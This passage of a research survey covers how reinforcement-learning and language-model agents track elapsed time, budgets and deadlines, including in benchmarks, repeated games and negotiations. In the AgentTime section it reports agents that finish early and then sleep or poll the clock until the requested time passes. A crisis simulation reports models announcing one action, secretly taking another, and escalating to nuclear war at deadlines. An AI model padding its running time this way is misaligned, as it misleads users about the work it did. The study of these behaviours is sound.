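| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |

The perfect scores for the smallest recurrent agents come from the few runs in which they learned to deliver soup. When tested on durations they had not been trained on, agents that passed the test generally became more likely to choose the "long" counter as the duration increased.

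The memoryless agent did much worse here than its counterpart in the gaze task. One likely reason is that it has to collect the soup from the oven before choosing a counter. If it had been using its position to record the time, this trip could erase the record. In the gaze task, the agent's gaze could move straight from its timing path to the target.

Timing several ovens was much harder for the agents than timing one. In another version of the task, two or three ovens started at different times and the agent had to judge how long each had run. Recurrent agents succeeded on an average of 79% of these judgements with two ovens, but on about a quarter with three.

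### What helps timing transfer to new durations

Ordinary recurrent networks tend to learn short intervals faster than long ones. Kabir and colleagues designed a memory that treats short and long intervals more evenly. Its first layer holds fading traces of past events, each updated at every step by

new trace = e^(−s) × old trace + current input

where s sets how quickly the trace fades. A second layer combines these traces so that, after an event, its units peak one after another. The peak times grow by a constant ratio. With eight units covering 1 to 1,000 steps, each peaks about 2.7 times as late as the one before. If every delay doubles, the pattern of activity shifts along the row of units but largely keeps its shape.

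The researchers tested this memory on a simpler version of the interval-reproduction task, where a response had to be within 20% of the correct duration. After 100,000 trials, the average success rates were:

| Memory | Trained intervals (10, 20, … 100 steps) | Untrained intervals (15, 25, … 95 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| New design | 85% | 76% |
| LSTM | 29% | 21% |

At the untrained interval of 15 steps, the LSTM did better than the new design, succeeding 60% of the time compared with 20%. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM might have learned every interval with much more training, which fits its near-perfect performance in the gaze task. The advantage they measured is therefore mainly faster learning.

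In a further test, the researchers added a layer that responds to a pattern of activity wherever it appears along the row of units, and trained the agent to classify intervals as short or long. They then stretched every duration in the task to two and four times its original length. The agent still performed perfectly without retraining, while one with an ordinary recurrent network did not.

This agent succeeds because it responds to the ratios between durations and largely ignores their absolute length. This helps if the whole task slows down, but could hurt if a deadline stays fixed, because the agent then has to tell 100 steps from 200.

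### From elapsed time to remaining time

An agent that can measure an interval may still not know when its episode will end. In these experiments, a visible event such as a flash or an oven switching on usually marked when to start timing, and most of the intervals were no longer than 100 steps. None of the researchers tested whether an agent had worked out when its episode would end, and some of the clocks would not help it do so. The video agent's rhythm repeats every four frames, so it is at the same point on frame 4 as on frame 20, and the agent can't tell from the rhythm alone which interval is the last.

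An agent that keeps its own count of elapsed time can work out how much time remains if every episode has the same length, just as it could with a count supplied by its designers. If the length varies, the agent also needs to observe something that reliably indicates the limit, such as the colour of the floor.

The count also has to be precise enough for the decision that depends on it. The simulated Hopper gained distance by diving just before step 300. If its estimate of elapsed time were typically off by 10%, it would misjudge that moment by about 30 steps, and might fall long before the end or never dive.

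An agent that counts steps perfectly can still misjudge how much time it has left if the time limit changes after training. A robot trained only on 1,000-step rounds would act at step 400 as though it had 600 steps left, even in a round that stops at 500. A countdown would show that it had 100, though the robot would also need to have learned what to do with so little time left.

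## Tests of language-model agents given time or token budgets

A language model receives the whole transcript of its work each time it adds to the transcript, so in principle it could count its own tokens. But a token count doesn't show how many seconds have passed, because the speed of generation depends on the hardware, and a program that the model starts may run for an hour and add only one line to the transcript. The transcript also doesn't include the time or token limit unless someone has put it there.

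Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the time an agent needs for N rounds of work as

total time = Σ (generation time in round i + tool time in round i), for i = 1 to N

A token limit doesn't account for how long each move takes, and an experiment with text adventure games showed why this matters. Several sizes of Qwen3, an openly available family of models, played the games on the same hardware. In a game called *Detective*, with no delay after each move and a budget of 50 to 120 seconds, the model with 8 billion parameters scored higher than those with 14 and 32 billion. It generated text faster and so could make more moves. When a delay made each move take about 50 seconds, all the models had time for a similar number of moves, and the largest did best in every game.

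### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's AgentTime benchmark tests three skills: working for a requested time, predicting how long a task will take, and estimating afterwards how long it took. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include exam questions, programming, office work and machine-learning research.

The researchers tested the first skill by having each agent do each task three times from scratch, with a different requested time for each run. Each requested time was typically four times the next shortest, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and agents could stop whenever they chose.

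An agent here is a model plus its *harness*, the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in the company's Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex harness.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Change in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1 times longer |
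| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0 times longer |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9 times longer |

The typical error is the average factor by which runs were shorter or longer than requested. With an error of 2.86, a run that should last 20 minutes would end after about 7 or 57 minutes.

The last column compares runs of the same task. This is important because the researchers made longer requests for harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Within each task, they fitted

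running time ∝ (requested time)^s

An agent that follows requests perfectly has s = 1, and one that ignores them has s = 0. The value of s was 0.90 for Astra, 0.58 for Sol and 0.24 for Fable. Astra therefore ran about 12 times longer when the request was 16 times longer (16^0.90 ≈ 12.1).

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It overran on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It followed requests more closely on five benchmarks of open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On those benchmarks, s was 0.77, so a request 16 times longer made it work about 8.5 times longer, compared with 1.6 times on the other benchmarks. Even so, on one optimisation problem it worked for only 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the requests were 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

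The 5% margin is strict for short requests, since it allows an error of less than four seconds on a 75-second request. About two thirds of Astra's misses were overruns on a task's shortest request. The shares in the table therefore make Astra look less reliable than its typical error does.

To find out whether the harness caused the differences, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. The last column follows from the fitted values of s:

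| Model | Harness | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Change in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex (usual) | 61% | 12.8 times longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 8.7 times longer |
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code (usual) | 5% | 1.2 times longer |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 1.9 times longer |

Both models responded more to the request in Codex, but responses differed far more between models than between harnesses. The swapped runs also went through a different service provider, which may explain part of Astra's drop in Claude Code. When the researchers repeated some of Astra's usual Codex runs through that provider, 7 of 20 finished on time, compared with 12 of 20 before.

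An agent can't use a clock until it checks it. On a chemistry question with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable reasoned for ten minutes in Codex before it first checked the time. It then counted the 75 seconds from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. A robot with a time feature can't make this mistake, because every observation includes the time.

### What agents did with extra time

An agent can finish on time without working until the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep until the time was nearly up. In another 74, it spent the final part of the run re-checking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

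Sleeping was more common in the runs that looked most successful. Astra had 49 on-time runs on tasks other than exam questions. It was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end in only 11 of them, was re-checking in 24, and slept in 14. Fable had only four such runs and was still working near the end of all four. On one exam question, though, Fable had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then called the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

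Extra time usually did not improve scores. For each of the three agents, nearly two thirds of tasks received the same score at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and 23% to 25% received a higher one. Astra's scores fell on about 13% of tasks, although it worked about 12 times longer. Each agent did each task only once per requested time, so chance differences between runs probably explain some of the gains as well as the losses.

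Many of these tasks leave little to do once the agent has a correct answer. An agent maximizing only its score would stop at that point, however much time remained, so finishing early often did not lower Fable's score, but sometimes it did. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when the requested time was 15 minutes and 100% when it was an hour.

Ma and colleagues also found that the effect of a larger time budget depended on the task. Larger budgets clearly raised scores in text adventure games, where each extra move can earn points. They made little difference when the agent had to train a machine-learning model, because the first few versions of its code often determined the final result.

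### Estimating time before and after the work

In the forecasting test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how many minutes a task would take. They compared the answer with the duration of a separate run that had no requested time.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6-fold |
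| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8-fold |

Fable made the most accurate forecasts of how long tasks would take but was the worst at working for a requested time, so poor forecasting can't be the main reason it missed the requested times. Astra's forecasts were off by a factor of nearly three, yet it usually stopped close to the requested time. It could do this without a good forecast by checking the clock and deciding whether to continue.

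Estimating how long a finished task had taken was easier. The researchers tested this on 23 tasks. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the agents' answers were almost exact. Without the tool, Sol was typically off by 7% when it could see its normal transcript. Its error grew to a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps, other explicit time cues and the model's encrypted reasoning. Fable's and Astra's errors reached a factor of about 2.6.

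Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. Without those questions, the typical errors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, even with the cues removed. The agents could still judge roughly how long a substantial task had taken, perhaps from the amount of work involved.

An ordinary transcript contains many clues to how much time has passed. Test programs print how many seconds they ran, file listings show when each file last changed, and the transcript itself gets longer as the agent works. In a preliminary study with 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events had a correlation with running time of 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The correlations for the agents' own estimates were slightly lower, at 0.86 and 0.48. An agent's accurate report of elapsed time is therefore weak evidence of any internal sense of duration.

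### Predicting what the rest of a task will need

An agent with a limited budget also has to judge, partway through a task, whether it has enough left to finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four settings: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require searching for information, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse. The researchers first recorded each agent doing the task without a budget. They then replayed the recording up to each turn, added a summary of what the agent had used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound, or declare the task impossible.

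The five models' ranges contained the true figure in only 0% to 50% of successful cases, depending on the model and setting. When a range missed, it was usually too low, for every model in every setting. The models that performed best weren't reliably the best estimators, with a correlation of only about 0.35 between the two abilities.

In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple projection. Every warehouse run lasted 12 turns, so the projected remaining cost after k turns was

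(cost so far / k) × 12 − cost so far

For example, if the agent had spent $3,000 after four turns, this projection would be another $6,000. The models usually predicted the storage space they would need more accurately than the projection did, but their predictions of how much money they would spend were often no better.

BAGEN's agents underestimated the resources they would need, whereas AgentTime's agents usually overestimated the time they would need. Both results can hold because the agents made different kinds of estimates. In most of BAGEN's settings, the models estimated tokens or money partway through a task, while in AgentTime they estimated before starting how many minutes the task would take. An agent could underestimate the tokens it needs and still overestimate the time if it also underestimates how fast it generates text. The two studies also used different models.

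Training improved the yes-or-no judgement of whether a run would succeed much more than it improved the ranges. On Sokoban, training on worked examples raised a small Qwen model's yes-or-no accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after worked examples and reinforcement learning. Yes-or-no accuracy can also be misleading, since two other small models trained on Sokoban reached 73% and 79%, but none of their ranges for successful runs contained the true figure. Models trained in one setting and then switched to another kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned in the first, so they had learned little about estimating budgets in general.

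### A running count of tool calls

In many tasks, the main limit on an agent is the number of tool calls it may make. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Budget Tracker, which adds a line after each tool result showing how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. The agent needs no further training.

The first test of the tracker used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With a budget of 100 searches and 100 page visits, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with the tracker and 12.6% without it. Without the tracker, it used an average of only 14 searches and one page visit. With both limits cut to 10, it scored 12.8% with the tracker and 10.3% without.

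The largest effect was in software repair. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, with a fixed limit on tool calls for each task:

| Limit on tool calls | Solved without the tracker | Solved with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | Not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

With a limit of 50 calls, the agent used about 46 per task on average, both with and without the tracker. Without the tracker, ten extra calls raised its success rate by 16 percentage points, so many runs were probably reaching the limit just before completing a repair. Adding the tracker raised the success rate slightly more without any extra calls, probably because it led the agent to finish its repair in time.

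This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the count, because the tracker's instructions also prescribe tactics. Under these instructions, an agent with at least 70% of its search budget left should try three to five varied queries at once. Between 10% and 30%, it should make one focused query to check a single fact or settle on an answer. The coding version used nearly the same instructions, adapted to its own tools. To measure the effect of the count alone, researchers would have to compare three agents: one with only the limit, one with the limit and a running count, and one with the count and the tactics.

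Liu and colleagues also built BATS, a more elaborate system that uses the same count. BATS checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question, then decides, based on the remaining budget, whether to pursue the same lead, try another or stop. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%, but it made about 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents. On a sample of 200 questions, BATS also beat a majority vote over repeated ordinary attempts that made as many tool calls, so the extra tool calls alone don't explain the improvement.

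### Answers that run out of tokens

A limit on the number of tokens a model may generate works like the time limit of an episode. A model that reaches the limit partway through its reasoning may leave no final answer to grade. Lin and colleagues set limits of 2,500 tokens for Sokoban and 3,500 for search questions, and counted any run that exceeded them as a failure.

As with the walking robots, how training should treat a cut-off answer depends on whether the same limit will apply when the model is used. Suppose a model needs 20,000 tokens to solve a problem, but training stops every answer at 16,384. If the unfinished answer earns nothing, training makes all its steps less likely, even if the reasoning was sound. This is appropriate if users will impose the same limit, because the model has to learn to be brief, but if they will allow 32,000 tokens, the training teaches the model to give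 up a method that would have worked.

Designers can avoid that mistake by leaving unfinished answers out of the update, but training then gives the model no direct incentive to finish in time. If the limit varies and the model can't see it, neither approach is right in every case, because the model can't distinguish situations that differ only in their limit (state aliasing).

Ma and colleagues describe earlier methods that train models to adapt their output to a token budget, including BudgetThinker, which uses special control tokens. Their own method trains models to adapt their output to a time budget in seconds.

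### Training a model to meet a deadline

In *Timely Machine*, the user's request states the time limit, and the model can call a tool that returns the elapsed seconds. The model has to subtract to find the time remaining. In one example, it had 5.31 seconds to calculate the height of a cylinder. Its first check showed that 0.54 seconds had passed, and it worked out that about 4.77 were left. After solving the equation, it checked again at 1.36 seconds and gave the answer.

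Ma and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters in two stages. It first learned to imitate worked examples, including a million from a larger model that had used the timer under various limits. It then practised with reinforcement learning. For an answer that took time t under a limit T, the reward was

0 if t was greater than T

f if the answer was on time but wrong

f + r + λ · sin(πt / 2T) if it was on time and right

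where f rewards a correctly formatted answer within the limit, r rewards accuracy, and λ sets the size of a bonus for using the available time. The bonus rises steeply at first and then levels off. A right answer halfway through the limit earns 71% of it, and one at 90% earns 99%. Waiting beyond that point gains almost nothing and risks the whole reward.

During training, the researchers also multiplied the generation time by a varying factor to imitate faster and slower computers. The same number of tokens could therefore take different amounts of time, which gave the model a reason to rely on the timer.

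They tested the result with a limit of 0.75 times the duration of a run without any limit. The table shows the share of answers that arrived on time for two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and a set of difficult science questions, GPQA Diamond:

| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After imitating examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
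| Then reinforcement learning with no time limit | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the time limit | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning with the time limit added nothing on MATH. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests the test had 30 problems. If so, this training gained only two problems there. Its effect is clearer when compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers regardless of time and undid much of what the model had learned about deadlines.

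The fully trained model was also more accurate than the original under the same time limit, scoring 33.3% versus 26.7% on AIME, 36% versus 20% on GPQA Diamond and 52% versus 42% on MATH. It reasoned for longer when given more time, while the untrained Qwen models hardly changed. Longer reasoning could be more careful work or padding, and the bonus rewards both. The cylinder example shows no padding, since the model answered after a quarter of its time and would have earned only 39% of the bonus.

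Its scores on text adventure games rose much more, from 2.3 to 27.5 in one case. These gains are weaker evidence of a general skill, because the 16 training games included all four games in the main test.

### From knowing the time to acting on it

Several models had access to a timer but still didn't adjust to the time they had left. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is larger than the trained model, also called the timer on every problem in the 0.75 test, but it finished only 33% of the AIME problems on time, compared with 53% for the trained model. GPT-5.1 checked the timer on 8% of the MATH problems and finished 34% of them on time. It usually reasoned without stopping to check.

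Another benchmark, TicToc, tests how well agents decide when to look up information again as it ages. For example, an agent that looked up a train's departure an hour ago should probably check again before advising a passenger. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents kept making these decisions poorly even when they could see timestamps.

Some agents also predict failure too late. On runs that failed, Lin and colleagues found that models still rated the task achievable more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The ratings changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping each run as soon as the model rated the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have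 succeeded. The savings would be smaller in practice because these figures don't count the tokens needed to produce the ratings.

In these tests, agents adapted better when something connected the time or budget to a decision. Budget Tracker gave the agent a list of tactics for each budget level, the stopping rule relied on an outside program, and the timed Qwen model was trained with deadlines. The robot arm in Jia and Chen's experiments likewise made little use of its time inputs until its reward depended on punctuality. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that Astra's control over its running time may come from reinforcement learning that emphasises instructions about duration, though their experiments don't test this.

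## Bargaining and repeated games with a known end

When an agent deals with others, a known end changes how they treat each other as well as how much each can still earn. Agents often cooperate to keep the other side cooperating in later rounds, and this reason no longer applies in the last round.

### Unravelling from a known last round

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

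If they play repeatedly, each can punish a defection by defecting in later rounds. But suppose both know that there will be exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both defect then. Nothing they do in round 9 can change that, so they defect in round 9 too. The same argument applies to round 8 and every earlier round, and each player ends up with 10 points instead of 30.

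This is backward induction with two players, and it applies however distant the end is. It rules out cooperation from the first round of a 1,000-round game just as it does in a ten-round game, whereas a robot working alone can often ignore a deadline that is far enough away. A clock can therefore leave agents worse off. Unlike an agent acting alone, which can ignore a clock it doesn't need, a player who ignores this one will lose points to an opponent who uses it.

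The argument depends on the strong assumptions that each player cares only about its own points and expects the other to reason the same way. Suppose the opponent instead plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, always defecting earns 14 points against this opponent and always cooperating earns 30. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32.

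### When nobody knows which round is the last

Cooperation can survive if another round is always possible. The probability δ that the game continues after each round discounts future payoffs in the same way as the discount factor γ.

Suppose both players use a *grim trigger*: they cooperate until someone defects, then defect for the rest of the game. A player who keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

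A player who defects now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ, the chance of another round, must be at least 0.5. The threat is credible because, once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is the best reply.

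Above this threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, since two players who expect each other to defect will both defect at any δ. The threshold also depends on how defection is punished. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, cooperate in the next round for 0 points, and then return to mutual cooperation. This earns 5 points over two rounds instead of 3 + 3δ, so cooperation needs a δ of at least two thirds.

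### Changing the chance of another round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that the game would end after each round for language models playing with the same payoffs. Ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and two language models entered each tournament, with two copies of each. The tournament ran for five phases, and strategies that scored well made up more of the population in the next phase. Before every move, the models received the rules, the chance of the game ending, and the history of the match.

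The table compares expected points against a grim trigger with how often two of the models cooperated against all opponents:

| Chance of ending after each round | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (δ = 0.9) | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% (δ = 0.75) | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% (δ = 0.25) | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

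Gemini almost stopped cooperating when δ fell below the threshold, and it grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase.

GPT-4o mini's higher cooperation rate at 75% may not mean that it responded to the horizon in the wrong direction. With such short matches, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the opponent has done anything. A model that opens by cooperating and later retaliates will cooperate more often in short matches, even if its strategy stays the same. This can't explain Gemini's drop, since Gemini must have changed its opening move. The smaller difference between Gemini's first two rates is harder to interpret, because the mix of opponents also differed and each tournament ran only once.

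The matches also had a hard limit of 30 rounds, which is not in the list of what the prompt contained. If the players had known about the limit, the unravelling argument would have applied at every value of δ.

### Ten rounds with a stated end

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on games with a fixed length. The prompt gave the total number of rounds and the full history, so a model could always tell when it had reached the last round. The results below come from ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and similar games in which players can benefit at the group's expense.

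| Model | Cooperation in early rounds | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% in round 1 | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% in every round | Below 2.7% |

For comparison, Affonso cites experiments in which people cooperate about 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

The clearest response to the end is Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop in cooperation in round 10. Like the other most advanced models, it played only against fixed strategies. These take no account of the approaching end, so a change in the opponents' play can't explain the drop. The unravelling argument implies defecting from round 1. The model didn't do this, but it had no reason to against an opponent such as tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating until the last round earns 32 points, while defecting throughout, as GPT-5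 Nano did, earns 14.

Opus's decline is more ambiguous. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after one defected. The results appear to combine cooperative and hostile opponents, so its lower cooperation in round 10 could be retaliation that had built up over the game. Opus still lost points by cooperating with some opponents in the last round, where defecting always scores higher.

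Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for Opus, but acknowledges that the model may not apply backward induction in these games. The figures for the most advanced models are also imprecise, because they played each game only once against each opponent.

### Calculation or textbook play

A language model may have been trained on many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma, including the advice to defect in a known last round, and it could follow this advice without reasoning about the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised play is of limited use in their tournaments, where the length of a match is uncertain and some opponents are other language models. However, textbooks also advise defecting when the future is short, and following that advice is enough to produce Gemini's near-total defection at a 75% chance of ending.

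The models' explanations don't settle the question either. Two other language models judged whether each explanation in a sample mentioned the horizon. Where the two judgments agreed, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 explanations at the 75% setting, and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. At the 25% setting, Gemini cooperated on 62.5% of the moves where it mentioned the horizon and 81.6% of those where it didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that reasoning about the horizon shaped the decisions. But a model that was going to defect anyway, perhaps because its opponent had just defected, might add the risk of the game ending as another reason. GPT-4o mini also sometimes stated the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust.

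Disguising the game makes recall harder. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, and later Affonso, labelled the options with random neutral letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect". A model can still recognise the payoffs. Neither study varied the stated length of the game, so a better test would tell some models that there are ten rounds and others that there are twenty. If the late defection moved from round 10 to round 20, the model would be responding to the stated end rather than to the number of rounds it had played. That result still wouldn't rule out a memorised rule to defect in the last round.

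Changing the payoffs would test for calculation more directly. A model could be told that its opponent uses a grim trigger and that δ is 0.4. If mutual cooperation earns each player 4 points instead of 3, the threshold for cooperation falls to 0.25 and the model should cooperate. If mutual cooperation still earns 3 but mutual defection earns 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to two thirds and the model should defect. A rule such as "defect when the game will probably end soon" gives the same answer in both cases, so only a model that took both the payoffs and the horizon into account would get both right.

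### Negotiating against a clock

In a negotiation, a deadline can encourage agreement because both sides lose if they run out of time. Sehgal and colleagues cite experiments in which people concede more as a deadline approaches and agreements cluster near the end. They use simulated job negotiations to test whether language models adapt in the same way.

Two agents, playing a hiring manager and a candidate, negotiate several issues at once, such as salary, signing bonus, holiday and start date. Each has a private table of the points it earns for each outcome. They want opposite things on some issues and the same thing on others, and both can gain by trading concessions. On each turn, an agent sends a message with a proposed contract, accepts the other side's latest offer, or takes an outside option that ends the talks.

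Each message uses up time as though someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. Both agents know this, so even those that hear the limit only once could estimate the time left from the length of the conversation. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, averaged over the three time limits (four to six minutes), with 100 negotiations per limit:

| Model | Limit stated once | Remaining time shown every turn |
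|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, maximum reasoning | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0% | 3.0% |

Five of the ten differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results near zero are weak evidence about timekeeping, because an agent may fail for other reasons. GPT-5, for example, reasoned for so long that its negotiations averaged only about 2.5 messages.

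The researchers studied GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version then used in ChatGPT, in more detail. When they replaced the time limit with a limit of 5 to 9 turns, 98% to 100% of its negotiations ended in a deal. With a time limit stated only once, negotiations averaged 6.7 messages, so the agents usually had enough turns to agree. Negotiations failed mainly because the agents didn't accept offers. With a countdown, the total value of first offers barely changed, but the agents' odds of accepting an offer of a given value were more than six times as high.

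The agents could therefore bargain well enough. But the comparison with turn limits doesn't prove that they were unable to track time, because a turn limit also removes the need to decide how long each message should be. They might also have known roughly how much time was left without acting on it.

Further tests suggest that both estimating the time left and acting on it matter. In one test, each message to GPT-5.1-chat-latest included a reminder to act with urgency because the deadline was approaching, but didn't state how much time was left. Agents reached more deals with this reminder than with the countdown. An agent can follow such a reminder from the first turn without knowing the time left, so the countdown's benefit may come partly from prompting agents to settle.

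In May 2026, the researchers added one condition in which they repeated the original limit every turn and another in which they told agents to estimate, before acting, how much time was left. The table shows how many percentage points the deal rate changed compared with stating the limit once. The countdown has two figures because the researchers reran it alongside each new condition.

| Model | Original limit repeated | Told to estimate the time | Countdown |
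|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +12.4 | +28.0 and +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +34.0 | +20.7 and +22.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −2.7 | −2.0 | +9.0 and +19.0 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest made more deals when it estimated the time itself than when it saw the exact figure. It could therefore adapt to the deadline but usually didn't unless something prompted it to, so its original failure wasn't simply an inability to keep time. Only the countdown helped GPT-5 mini. Without the simulated speaking delay, GPT-5 mini reached a deal in at least 95% of negotiations when the limit was stated once, but in only 21% to 60% when it was told to estimate the time.

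How much a countdown can help depends on the length of the deadline. Without the speaking delay, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed almost no deals in 15 seconds and nearly all of them in two minutes or more, with or without a countdown. At 30 seconds, the countdown raised its deal rate from 1% to 84%.

### Crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw the options only as verbal descriptions, but the simulation also gave each one a number, including 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for full strategic war.

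Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 escalated much further with a deadline. The median of its highest escalation level in each game was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended games. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. Claude's median was about 850 in both groups, but it won all six of its open-ended games and only two of six with a deadline.

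A deadline gives a losing player two reasons to escalate. The player has little time left to recover by safer means, like the car that overtakes when it is running out of steps, and the other side can't retaliate after the last turn. In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 chose actions at levels 175 and 80 on the two turns before the last, then a nuclear campaign at level 725 on the last turn. A rule that simulates accidents by occasionally replacing an action with a more extreme one turned the campaign into full strategic war. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other full strategic war, after the model had chosen level 950.

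The opponents also knew the deadline but didn't always expect it to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. In the game about regime survival, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats and predicted a conventional attack on the last turn. Claude made a similar mistake in another game, when it was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. To use a deadline well against an opponent, an agent has to work out how the deadline changes both sides' incentives.

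The difference between the two groups of games may not come from the deadline alone. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the stakes differed too. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included the regime's survival and the fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate these effects, but argues that timing is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

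GPT-5.2's sudden escalation on the last turn is better evidence of a response to the deadline, because the stakes stayed the same throughout that game. But this is one case, and only half of the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to run the same scenario many times with no deadline, with a deadline at turn 10 and with a deadline at turn 20, and check whether the escalation happens later when the deadline is later.

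## Reports from deployed language-model agents

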